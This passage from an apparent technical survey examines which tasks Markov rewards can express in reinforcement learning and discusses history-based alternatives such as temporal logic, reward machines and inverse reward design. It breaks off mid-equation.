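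One kind of counterexample involves states that Bob never reaches. Suppose he starts in s₀ and never gets to s₁, but Alice accepts π₂₁ and rejects π₂₂. The two policies differ only in s₁, so they produce identical histories and every reward gives them equal returns. Bowling and colleagues assume that preferences between policies follow from preferences between the histories they produce, and Alice's preference violates this assumption. Defenders of Markov rewards can dismiss this counterexample because Alice will never see any difference between the two policies.

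The exclusive-or task is harder to dismiss. Bowling and colleagues say Markov rewards can't express it because it violates temporal γ-indifference, the axiom that an earlier step can shrink the gap between two continuations but not reverse the preference between them. Alice wants a₂ next if Bob took a₁ in s₀, and a₁ if he took a₂, so his first action reverses her preference about the second.

This diagnosis explains why the reward doesn't exist, but it is still reasonable for Alice to want a robot to keep going the way it started. Bowling and colleagues also mention a follow-up paper in which Abel and others resolved the counterexample by enlarging the state, so the result holds only for the states Alice was given.

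### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

For small environments, Alice doesn't have to guess whether her task is expressible. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that there isn't one. It relies on discounted visit counts, which make a policy's return a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

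1. Compute the visit counts of every acceptable policy.
2. Do the same for every neighbour, meaning a bad policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every neighbour to have a return lower by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above 0, these rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

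The last step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It can ignore the bad policies that aren't neighbours. Improving such a policy one state at a time eventually leads into the acceptable set, and the last policy before that must be a neighbour. Returns never fall along the way, so a reward that puts every neighbour below the acceptable policies also puts all the other bad policies below them.

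In the exclusive-or task, the program requires V₁₁ and V₂₂ each to be at least ε below the common return of π₁₂ and π₂₁. Adding the two requirements gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ ≤ V₁₂ + V₂₁ − 2ε. Since V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁, ε can't be above 0, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

Similar programs handle orderings of policies and of trajectories. The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of Alice's list, although the list can be very long. This requires that Alice can use any numbers as rewards. If she can use only 0 and 1, Abel and colleagues show that deciding whether any such reward fits a policy ordering is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

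They then ran the algorithm on random tasks to see how often it finds a reward. Each data point came from 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in an environment with four states and three actions. They varied six parameters, including the number of states, the discount factor and the randomness of the transitions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. More sets passed the looser test than the strict one, and larger sets were less often expressible. The clearest trend was that expressibility fell as the policies in a set differed more from one another.

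A simple count helps to explain this trend. Two policies can be the only optimal ones only if they differ in exactly one state, since otherwise policies that combine their actions from different states would be optimal too. With four states and three actions, there are 3⁴ = 81 policies, and each differs from only eight others in exactly one state, so a Markov reward can express at most one in ten pairs.

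But Alice doesn't choose her tasks at random. She is likely to accept policies because they have something in common, such as keeping away from the fire. So although the experiment shows that inexpressible sets are common among all possible sets, it doesn't estimate how often a designer would want one.

In another experiment, Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to write a reward for the grid with the fire. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, which never step towards the fire from a neighbouring square and rely on chance slips to get past it. Over 50 runs, a Q-learning agent quickly found an acceptable policy with the new reward. The speed is unsurprising, because someone had already worked out the right behaviour and built it into the reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent settled on slightly different behaviour.

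### One reward for several environments

The algorithm requires a known environment, but Alice may want a reward that works in several. Abel and colleagues show that she can combine the requirements for several environments into one linear program. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each environment even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

In their example, Bob begins in either s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. Alice wants him to take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In the first environment, a₁ means "stay" and a₂ means "switch", so the acceptable behaviour takes Bob to s₁ and keeps him there. A reward of 1 in s₁ and −1 in s₂ expresses this. In the second environment, the two actions swap meanings, so the acceptable behaviour takes him to s₂ and keeps him there, and the two rewards have to be swapped.

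This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. If Alice can also reward actions, she can reward a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂, which works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspected that even these rewards could not express some other tasks, and an ordering with a tie is one example. Suppose Alice ranks the four earlier policies over s₀ and s₁ with π₁₁ first, π₂₂ last, and π₁₂ and π₂₁ tied in between. Let d₀ be the extra reward for a₁ over a₂ in s₀, and d₁ the same in s₁. With γ at 0.9, the tie requires d₀ = 0.9d₁ if Bob alternates between the states, but d₀ = 9d₁ if he spends one step in s₀ and the rest of time in s₁. Both d₀ and d₁ must be positive, so no reward over states and actions can satisfy both equations.

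Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will inhabit. This is true of demanding tasks like these, but many tasks require less exact knowledge. The coffee reward, for example, works in many buildings.

### Several objectives at once

Skalse and Abate look at three broad classes of task instead of single counterexamples. In the first, the designer has several Markov rewards and a rule for ranking policies by their expected returns J₁, J₂ and so on. They consider four such rules:

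- Maximise the first return, and use the later ones only to break ties.
- Maximise whichever return is lowest.
- Reach a minimum level on as many returns as possible.
- Maximise one return while keeping another above a minimum.

Their first theorem is that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking as the rule, so does some weighted sum of the original rewards, w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …. None of the four rules amounts to a weighted sum except in degenerate cases, such as when the same return is always the lowest.

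The theorem's proof again uses visit counts. Every expected return is linear in these counts, including the return of the combined reward. That return can depend on the counts only through J₁, J₂ and the other returns, so it must be a weighted sum of those returns, plus a constant.

For example, suppose a robot serves two flatmates and should maximise the lower of their returns. Four policies give them (10, 0), (0, 10), (0, 0) and (4, 4). The first three tie, since the lower return is 0 in each. A weighted sum of the two returns can produce these ties only if 10w₁ = 10w₂ = 0, so both weights must be 0. But then (4, 4) also ties with the others, although the rule ranks it first.

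Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a group's preferences and its members' preferences all have expected-utility form, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't follow directly from his, because a reinforcement learning agent can produce infinitely many histories but only some of the possible lotteries over them.

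A defender of Markov rewards can accept the theorem and argue that the rules are flawed. The fourth rule is the constrained goal that violates the independence axiom, and Bowling and colleagues think the fault lies with such goals. That reply is less convincing in the flatmates' case. Someone who wants to protect whoever is worse off has a recognisable idea of fairness, and would probably reject the axiom rather than abandon that idea.

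Adding memory to the reward doesn't always make a task expressible. Subramani and colleagues describe a designer who wants a certain history to occur with probability at least one half and doesn't care how much higher the probability is. Even a separate score for every complete history can't express this, because a score high enough to encourage the history also encourages the agent to make it as likely as possible.

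### Caution about risk

In the second class of tasks, the designer wants the agent to be careful. An ordinary agent prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5, because the gamble's expected value is 5.5. Many people would take the 5. Economists often model this caution with a concave utility function, which rises more and more slowly as the total grows. The square root, for example, gives the certain 5 a utility of 2.24 and the gamble an expected utility of 1.66.

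A designer can't build this caution into the reward by taking the square root of each step's reward. Without discounting, rewards of 4 and 0 would then tie with rewards of 1 and 1, although the first pair's total is twice the second's. The agent becomes averse to uneven rewards, even when there is no risk.

Skalse and Abate's second theorem shows that no other Markov reward works either. Suppose two Markov rewards have the same discount factor, which is at least 0.5, and their returns G₁ and G₂ rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order. Then

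G₁ = bG₂ + a

for some constants a and b, with b positive. Taking the square root or the logarithm of a return keeps the order but doesn't have this form, so neither can be the return of another Markov reward. The same is true of the other standard utility functions for risk aversion.

The condition on γ comes from the proof. In a history made up of only two kinds of step, in any order, the discounted count of the first kind is a sum of different powers of γ. If γ is at least 0.5, such sums can take every value from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). The returns of these histories then cover every value between the return of always taking the first step and that of always taking the second, so no nonlinear transformation can turn one return into another without changing how the histories are ranked.

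Skalse and Abate are unsure whether the condition is necessary, but the theorem does fail for small γ. If γ is 0.1 and each step earns 0, 1 or 2, changing the 2 to 1.5 preserves the order of all histories, because the first step on which two histories differ outweighs everything after it. But the new return is not a rescaled version of the old one. This matters little in practice, since designers typically set γ to 0.9 or more.

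A more important qualification is that the theorem applies to rankings of all sequences of states and actions, including those that can't occur. If the environment is shaped like a tree, so that only one path leads to each state, then each state records the whole past, and a designer can give the histories any returns she likes. But she would have to know the tree in detail, and her reward wouldn't carry over to another environment. In general, she would have to add past earnings to the state, as with the variance penalty in the previous section.

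### What the agent could do

A reward normally scores what happens, but some instructions concern what could happen. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent can follow this instruction without ever returning, as long as it never enters a state it can't return from. They call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

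Formally, a modal reward depends on the state, the action and the environment's whole transition function. Skalse and Abate prove in their third theorem that, in any one environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as the modal reward. They also prove that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transitions makes no real difference. The first result holds because the modal reward is just a function of states and actions once the transitions are fixed, and the second follows from the definitions.

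Suppose a storeroom door locks behind the robot in one building but not in another. The designer can penalise entering the storeroom in the first building, but the same penalty in the second would keep the robot out of a room it can leave. A reward over histories has the same problem, because a robot that enters the storeroom and stays there produces the same history in both buildings. Bowling and colleagues' preferences over histories can't represent this goal either.

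The designer could still write a separate list of forbidden rooms for each building. Skalse and Abate reply that this would be laborious and require detailed knowledge of the environment, whereas much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments nobody has mapped. This is a strong objection if the robot will explore unfamiliar places, but a weak one if it will only work in a single warehouse.

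They also explain why a designer might want modal instructions. An agent trained in a simulator may learn to pass very close to danger because this looks safe in the simulator. Telling the agent to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state leaves a margin for the simulator's errors.

An agent may still be able to learn a task that no fixed Markov reward expresses. Skalse and Abate sketch an agent that learns, alongside its main task, how easily it could return to the start from each state. It then uses these estimates to compute its reward. They didn't implement this, but specialised algorithms already exist for some tasks in each of the three classes.

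### Objectives with different discount factors

Skalse and Abate assume that all of a designer's objectives have the same discount factor. If they don't, a Markov reward may be unable to express even a plain sum of the objectives. Suppose a robot serves a patient objective, with a discount factor of 0.9, and an impatient one, with a discount factor of 0.5. It must choose between a reward of 1 for the patient objective and a reward of 1.5 for the impatient one.

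| When the robot chooses | 1 for the patient objective | 1.5 for the impatient objective |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| One step later, as valued now | 0.90 | 0.75 |

If the choice is immediate, the robot should favour the impatient objective. If the choice is one step away, the robot should plan to favour the patient one. But once the robot reaches that choice, it is immediate, so the robot switches to the impatient objective. A Markov reward can't produce this reversal, because waiting multiplies the value of both options by the same discount factor. The reversal also violates temporal γ-indifference.

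*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how badly such an agent can do. Every day it chooses between work, which gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play, which gives 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Working forever is worth 3.00 in total, playing forever is worth 1.00, and the best plan, playing once and then working forever, is worth 3.20. But the agent faces the same choice every day, so it keeps putting off work and ends up playing forever, the worst of the three plans. To follow the best plan, it would have to remember that it had already played.

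Pitis turns this into an impossibility theorem. The theorem assumes that the preferences for each objective, and for their combination, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's choices match tomorrow's preferences. The combination must also be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. No Markov way of combining the objectives meets these conditions for all discount factors, even if the discount may vary with the state and action.

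The core of the proof is short. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must be a weighted sum, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Compare two continuations that follow the same step, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between their values for the two objectives. Seen from before the step, the combined difference is w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂. For the combination to have a discount factor γ of its own, we need

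w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂ = γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)

This has to hold for every pair of differences, so γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ.

Pitis avoids the impossibility by letting the weights depend on the history. Each step multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the robot's case, the weights after one step are 0.9 and 0.5, so the options are worth 0.90 and 0.75 and the robot keeps to its plan. This adds only one number per objective to the state.

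One way to resist the theorem is to insist on a common discount factor, in which case an ordinary weighted sum is enough. Pitis leaves open whether some rate of discounting is objectively right. Another way to resist it is to question dynamic consistency, which lets the first moment's preferences control everything that follows. Pitis considers this a strong argument against relying on dynamic consistency over long periods, since people shouldn't be stuck with their ancestors' preferences. He proposes a compromise that gradually reduces the influence of past preferences. In a version of the work-and-play problem where the agent's tastes change over the first ten steps, one such scheme gives the first day's planner 3.105 out of a possible 3.200 and still lets the later tastes take over.

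## The case for defining rewards over histories

People usually describe a task as a sequence of events, such as fetching the coffee and then going to the office. To express such a task with a Markov reward, a designer first has to work out which facts about the past matter and add them to the state. Proponents of history-based rewards propose that the designer describe the sequence directly in a formal language and let an algorithm construct the extra state.

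### Rewarding behaviour

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) argue for defining rewards over histories in planning problems in *Rewarding Behaviors*. They argue that it is usually easy to find a state that makes a robot's movements Markov, but often harder to find one that makes its rewards Markov. Finding such a state by hand takes ingenuity, especially if it has to stay small.

Their designer writes a list of logical formulas and attaches a number to each. At every step, the agent's reward is the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far. The formulas look backwards, because an agent should earn rewards for what has already happened. They use the operators "previously" (one step ago), "once" (at some point up to now), "always in the past" and "since". For a robot that takes coffee orders, the designer could reward:

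- any delivery after an order: delivered now, and once ordered
- only the first delivery after an order: delivered now, and previously (not delivered since ordered)
- quick deliveries: separate rewards for delivering within one, two and three steps of an order, so that the fastest delivery earns all three

An agent can evaluate these formulas without storing its whole history. For example, "once ordered" is true now if somebody is ordering coffee now or if "once ordered" was true one step ago, so the agent only needs to store one bit. Bacchus and colleagues' algorithm applies rules like this to the formulas and adds the relevant facts about the past to each state. They prove that the resulting MDP has a Markov reward and is equivalent to the original problem.

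The number of extra states depends on the formula. In one of Bacchus and colleagues' examples, the agent earns a reward if Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. If P and Q are the only propositions, the original problem has four states and the enlarged one has twelve. But if the reward depends on whether P was true n steps ago, the agent has to record whether P was true at each of the last n steps, which can require 2ⁿ versions of a state, or about a million for n = 20.

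Abel and colleagues doubted that an agent could learn a reward over histories, because there are too many histories to give each one its own reward. Formulas avoid this problem by grouping all histories into a few classes and giving every history in a class the same reward.

### Linear temporal logic

Later work more often uses linear temporal logic, or LTL, which looks forwards. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps, and each step makes certain propositions true, such as "coffee" or "office". Besides the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), the logic has operators for time:

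- ○p, "next p": p is true at the next step.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later step.
- □p, "always p": p is true now and at every later step.

The coffee errand is ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office), which means the agent eventually gets coffee and, from that point, eventually reaches the office. The formula ◇coffee ∧ ◇office also requires both events but allows either order. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from a game like Minecraft. "Always avoid zombies" is □¬zombie, and "if it's night, stay in the shelter" is □(night → shelter). *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that should open the living room window but stay out of the room until the stove is off. If "stove" means that the stove is on,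 the formula is ◇window ∧ (¬room U ¬stove).

An agent only has a finite history, so it matters whether a finite history can show that a formula is satisfied or violated. A formula is co-safe if every sequence that satisfies it has a finite beginning that guarantees success. The errand is co-safe, because nothing that happens after the delivery can undo it. A formula is safe if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that guarantees failure. □¬zombie is safe, because a single zombie is enough to violate it. A formula is sure to be co-safe if it has no "always" and applies "not" only to single propositions. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses formulas of this kind for robot instructions such as approaching a bucket, grasping its handle and lifting it onto a table.

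The task □◇office requires the agent to keep returning to the office forever, so no finite history can guarantee success or failure. Vaezipoor and colleagues give a reward of 1 when a history guarantees success, −1 when it guarantees failure and 0 otherwise, so an agent with this task would always receive 0. They suggest instead giving an appropriate reward after a very large number of steps, such as a million.

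Some ordinary-looking formulas have a similar problem. Vaezipoor and colleagues write "go to red, then green, but don't touch blue" as ◇(red ∧ ◇green) ∧ □¬blue. After visiting red and green, the agent could still touch blue, so no finite history guarantees success and the agent never gets the reward of 1. The formula ¬blue U (red ∧ (¬blue U green)) avoids this by using "until" (U) to forbid blue only until the agent has finished. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) write their tasks this way in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*.

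### Rewriting the formula

An agent can keep track of an LTL task by rewriting the formula after each step so that it describes what still has to happen. This is called progression, and it follows a few rules:

- A proposition becomes "true" if it holds at this step and "false" if it doesn't.
- To progress a formula built with "and", "or" or "not", progress its parts.
- ○p becomes p.
- p U q becomes (q progressed) ∨ ((p progressed) ∧ (p U q)). Either q succeeds from this step, or p holds now and the whole requirement carries over.

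It follows that ◇p becomes (p progressed) ∨ ◇p, and □p becomes (p progressed) ∧ □p.

In the corridor, the agent starts with ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office). Nothing is true in the middle cell, S, so a step there leaves the formula as it was. When the agent enters C, "coffee" becomes true and the rules give

◇office ∨ ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office)

The second part can't be true unless the first is, so this simplifies to ◇office. When the agent then enters O, the formula becomes "true" and the agent gets its reward.

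Progression also handles "always move in the same direction", which no Markov reward over the squares of a grid can express. The formula is □north ∨ □east ∨ □south ∨ □west. After a first step north, only □north remains, and any later step in another direction turns it into "false". The four acceptable policies therefore receive a reward of 0, while a policy that changes direction receives a penalty at that step.

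Each rewritten formula is a combination of parts of the original, so only finitely many differ in meaning. Treating each distinct meaning as a state and drawing an arrow for each possible step gives a finite automaton. The corridor's automaton has three states: ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office), ◇office and "true". The directions automaton has six: the original formula, one formula for each direction, and "false".

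In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, although Camacho and colleagues report that existing translation tools work well in practice. An agent can also progress its formula as it acts, without building the whole automaton. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) lists this as an advantage of progression but notes that a reward for reaching "true" covers only co-safe tasks. For other LTL tasks, the agent must track more information.

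### The corridor as a product

The next step is to combine the automaton with the environment. This combination is called their product, and for the corridor we can build it as follows:

1. Choose a labelling function, which determines the propositions that are true at each step. Here, "coffee" is true when the agent enters C and "office" is true when it enters O.
2. Make each state of the product a pair, consisting of the agent's location and the formula it still has to satisfy.
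3. When the agent acts, change the location as before and progress the formula using the new location's label.
4. Give a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true" and 0 otherwise.

Let u₀ be the full errand and u₁ be ◇office. From the start, the agent can reach three pairs in which it still has a choice to make:

| Location and formula | Step left | Step right | Highest return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
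| S, u₀ | C, u₁ | Episode ends, reward 0 | 0.81 |
| C, u₁ | C, u₁ | S, u₁ | 0.90 |
| S, u₁ | C, u₁ | Episode ends, reward 1 | 1.00 |

This is the same enlarged MDP we got earlier by adding a "has coffee" bit, but here nobody had to design the bit by hand. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that, in general, the best stationary policy over pairs of state and formula has the same expected return as the best policy that uses the whole history.

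The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. The product's reward is Markov, and Bowling and colleagues already allow the designer's state to include a small automaton. The remaining disagreement is mostly practical, over whether a designer should write the state and reward by hand or describe the behaviour and derive both from that description.

### Reward machines

A designer can also skip the logic and write the automaton herself. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced reward machines for this purpose. In their later definition, a reward machine over a set of propositions has five parts:

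- U, a finite set of states
- u₀, the state in U where the machine starts
- F, a finite set of terminal states, which may be empty
- δᵤ, a function that gives the next state, based on the current one and the propositions that are true at this step
- δᵣ, a function that gives a Markov reward function for each state in U

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ just gives a number for each combination of state and true propositions.

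The corridor needs a machine with three states. It starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent enters C. If the agent enters O while the machine is in u₁, the machine moves to its terminal state and gives a reward of 1. Every other step gives 0. With γ at 0.9, the discounted value from the start is 0.81, as before.

An ordinary Markov reward is a reward machine with one state. A machine can also have loops and no terminal state, which suits a robot that patrols forever. Some reward machines have no equivalent in LTL. For example, a machine with two states can reward a robot on every second visit to the office. But as *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) notes, LTL over finite sequences covers only part of what finite automata can recognise, and it cannot tell odd numbers of visits from even ones.

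Camacho and colleagues propose reward machines as a common format and show how to translate several languages into it, including regular expressions, two of the LTL fragments and Bacchus and colleagues' backward-looking logic. A designer can then choose whichever language suits her task, and researchers don't have to write a new learning algorithm for each language.

### Learning from one step several times

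Most learning algorithms treat the reward function as a black box. Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason for this, because someone had to program the function. If the agent has access to the reward machine, it can learn much more from each step.

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. For every machine state u, including those the machine isn't in, the agent can look up the reward r and the next machine state u′ that would have followed. It then makes the usual Q-learning update, moving Q(s, u, a) towards

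r + γ max over actions a′ of Q(s′, u′, a′)

Toro Icarte and colleagues call these extra updates counterfactual experiences. In the corridor, an agent that walks straight to the office without coffee gets no reward. But the same step would have earned 1 in u₁, so the agent learns how to finish the errand before it has picked up coffee.

These updates are valid because the machine's state doesn't affect the probability of moving from s to s′, and the machine's own rules are known exactly. Each imagined experience therefore has the same probability as a real one from that state. Q-learning can learn from experience that its current policy didn't generate, so the usual convergence proof still applies. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, a table of Q-values converges to the optimal ones.

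This reasoning fails if the environment's state omits something that affects movement. For example, if carrying coffee slows the robot down, a fast step without coffee would give it the wrong idea of its speed with coffee. The designer would have to include the coffee in the environment's state as well.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the method on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The task was to run back and forth between two points as many times as possible in 1,000 steps. The reward machine gave 1,000 for each lap, and the robot received a small penalty for using large forces. By the end of training, the agent with counterfactual updates completed nine laps on average over 20 runs. An agent that learned a separate skill for reaching each point averaged about six, because it ran at full speed to each point and overshot. An agent that was given the machine's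 state but learned only from real experience was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

The experiment shows that an agent can benefit from seeing how its reward function works. It doesn't show that history-based rewards are better than Markov ones, because all three agents had the same reward and the same enlarged state.

The benefit also depends on the task. In a second half-cheetah task, the robot had to pass a series of points and earned the reward of 1,000 only at the last one. Counterfactual updates were unreliable here, because imagining a different machine state rarely turned an unrewarded step into a rewarded one. The agent with separate skills did best and reached the end in under 90 steps. Counterfactual updates also take more computation. For ten crafting tasks on a grid, they increased the average training time from 1.3 to 49 minutes.

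Learning separate skills has a more serious weakness when early choices are irreversible. Vaezipoor and colleagues describe two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, but the red square is in one room and the green square is in the other. If the task is equally likely to be "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", an agent that plans only to reach blue succeeds half the time, while one that sees the whole remaining formula can choose the right room every time.

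A reward machine can also supply a potential for reward shaping, because it is itself a small MDP that the designer can solve in advance. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that this shaping helped ordinary Q-learning on grids but did not help agents in continuous environments. Shaping can also produce strange intermediate rewards. In one coffee task, the robot receives 0.9 or more for stepping on a decoration and ending the episode in failure, although the optimal policy is still to deliver the coffee.

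### Counting, matching and parameters

A finite-state machine cannot count without limit. Suppose a robot should deliver exactly as many letters as it has picked up, however many that is. If the machine that assigns the rewards has k states, two of the k + 1 possible numbers of pickups from 0 to k must leave the machine in the same state. From then on, the machine gives the same rewards for the same deliveries in both cases, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

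Researchers have built richer machines for such tasks. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. This would suit a robot that should close doors in the reverse of the order it opened them. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters and adapts the counterfactual updates to them.

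*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language that engineers developed for checking running software. The language can store a value from one event and use it later. For example, a rule can require an agent that has moved north by some distance to move south by the same distance next. An ordinary reward machine would need separate states for each possible distance.

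In Donnelly and colleagues' main experiment, an agent on a grid reads a number N at square A, then must visit B, then C, and finally visit D N times. They compared their method with counting automata they had built for values of N up to 3. The counting automata failed above 3, while the new method learned the task for every value up to 10. But they acknowledge that they chose the cut-off of 3 arbitrarily, and a designer could have added more cases. The result mainly shows that their language saves the designer work. For values up to 3, counting automata with counterfactual updates learned faster.

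In an episode of at most 1,000 steps, no count can exceed 1,000, so a large enough finite machine can always replace a richer one. The richer machine saves the designer from writing out a thousand cases, but the agent still has to learn what to do in each of them. If the number of memory states is infinite, tabular learning is no longer guaranteed to converge. Donnelly and colleagues kept the number finite in their experiments.

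They also tested whether the agent needs to see the memory. With N fixed at 1, agents that could see the current state of the specification learned to succeed every time. An earlier system that used the same language but hid this state from the agent failed to learn the task reliably. As in the corridor, a correct history-based reward isn't enough if the agent can't tell how far it has got.

### Knowing what has happened

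All these methods depend on the labelling function. A formula about coffee is useful only if something reliably detects when the robot has coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect detectors and admit that this is unrealistic for many real problems. If a detector sometimes fails, it is unclear which state the machine should move to next.

Even rare errors can matter, because an error can change the machine's state and the change persists. Suppose a coffee detector gives a false alarm on one step in a hundred. After 100 steps without coffee, there is a 63 percent chance that the machine has moved to u₁, in which case it will reward the robot for arriving at the office empty-handed.

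According to Umili and colleagues, the large majority of work on temporal tasks assumes perfect labels. Some methods accept a detector that makes mistakes or outputs probabilities, but they don't improve it.

Pannacci and colleagues instead train the detector together with the policy. Their agent knows the formula and sees images and rewards, but nobody tells it which images show coffee or lava. During training, they replace the machine's single state with a probability for each state. In the corridor, a detector that is 80 percent sure of coffee at C would put the machine in u₁ with probability 0.8. If the agent then clearly enters the office, the predicted chance of a reward is also 0.8. When the reward arrives, training makes the detector more confident that C has coffee.

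They tested this on a grid where the agent had to visit items in order while avoiding one kind of object. The agent's average return was 0.990, compared with 0.992 for an agent that had the true labels and 0.031 for an earlier method that also worked without them. On similar avoidance tasks in a continuous environment, every method failed. Labelling wasn't the main obstacle, since the detector was still more than 95 percent accurate and even the agent with the true labels averaged only 0.002.

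Rewards don't always determine the labels. If the only task is to collect coffee and mail in either order, an agent that confuses the two will predict every reward correctly. Pannacci and colleagues reduce this problem by training on 10,000 different formulas, since a mistaken label that fits one task is likely to fail on another.

Even from perfect labels, the agent can't determine whether the designer specified the right task. If she forgets to mention the office decorations, her reward machine will reward a robot for delivering coffee even if it breaks them on the way. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines don't generally solve this problem, although they may make it easier to specify behaviour that extends over time.

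## The case for keeping the reward Markov and the designer's intent uncertain

Some researchers think the main difficulty in reward design is that designers leave things out, like the forgotten office decorations, and specify other things ambiguously. They think some ordinary Markov reward would usually be good enough, but that everything the designer tells the robot fits many different rewards. So they keep the reward Markov and give the robot a probability distribution over candidate rewards.

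### Why the evidence fits many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for a list R of rewards, one per state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

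(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities when the agent follows π and when it takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under π. The condition therefore means that no other action leads, on average, to next states with higher value. A reward of 0 everywhere always meets it, because all actions are then equally good.

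Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh show that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, doesn't change the best behaviour in any environment. The harmful ambiguity is between rewards that imply the same best behaviour in the environment where the teacher gave her demonstrations but different behaviour elsewhere. Watching the teacher in more environments rules out some of these rewards. If the learner can choose the environments freely, a small number is enough to recover any reward that isn't constant, up to scale and an added constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a related result for agents that randomise their actions in a standard way, when the learner observes them under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

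*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the exact set of rewards that fit a randomised, maximum-entropy policy. Teachers rarely provide complete knowledge of their policy, and even that would leave one free number in the reward for each state and time step. Potential-based shaping uses this same freedom.

A designer who writes a reward by hand also leaves gaps, because she usually has only a few environments in mind. Instructions in ordinary language leave other gaps. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) considers a user who tells a robot arm to "stay away" without saying from what. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller et al., 2026), a robot is told to find the barrel with hazardous contents and has to work out what counts as a hazard.

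Teachers also can't attend to everything at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't infer whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to show that she does.

The designer herself may not know which reward function represents her preferences. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that she could write her preferences down given enough time, but that she is uncertain about the reward function until she does. It therefore models the true reward as a random variable.

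When several rewards fit the data, researchers have commonly added assumptions until only one does, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead combines prior knowledge with the teacher's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

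*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to rewards that a designer has written herself. In the paper's example, she wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and drives through it.

"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that the robot treat the written reward, or proxy, as evidence about the true reward. Its main assumption is that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. The proxy is therefore evidence about what the designer wants in that environment, but possibly not in others.

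To make this precise, let the reward for a history be a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w be the true weights, v the weights the designer wrote and M the training environment. Let φ(v) be the expected feature totals of a robot that plans with v in M. The designer writes v with probability

P(v | w, M) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

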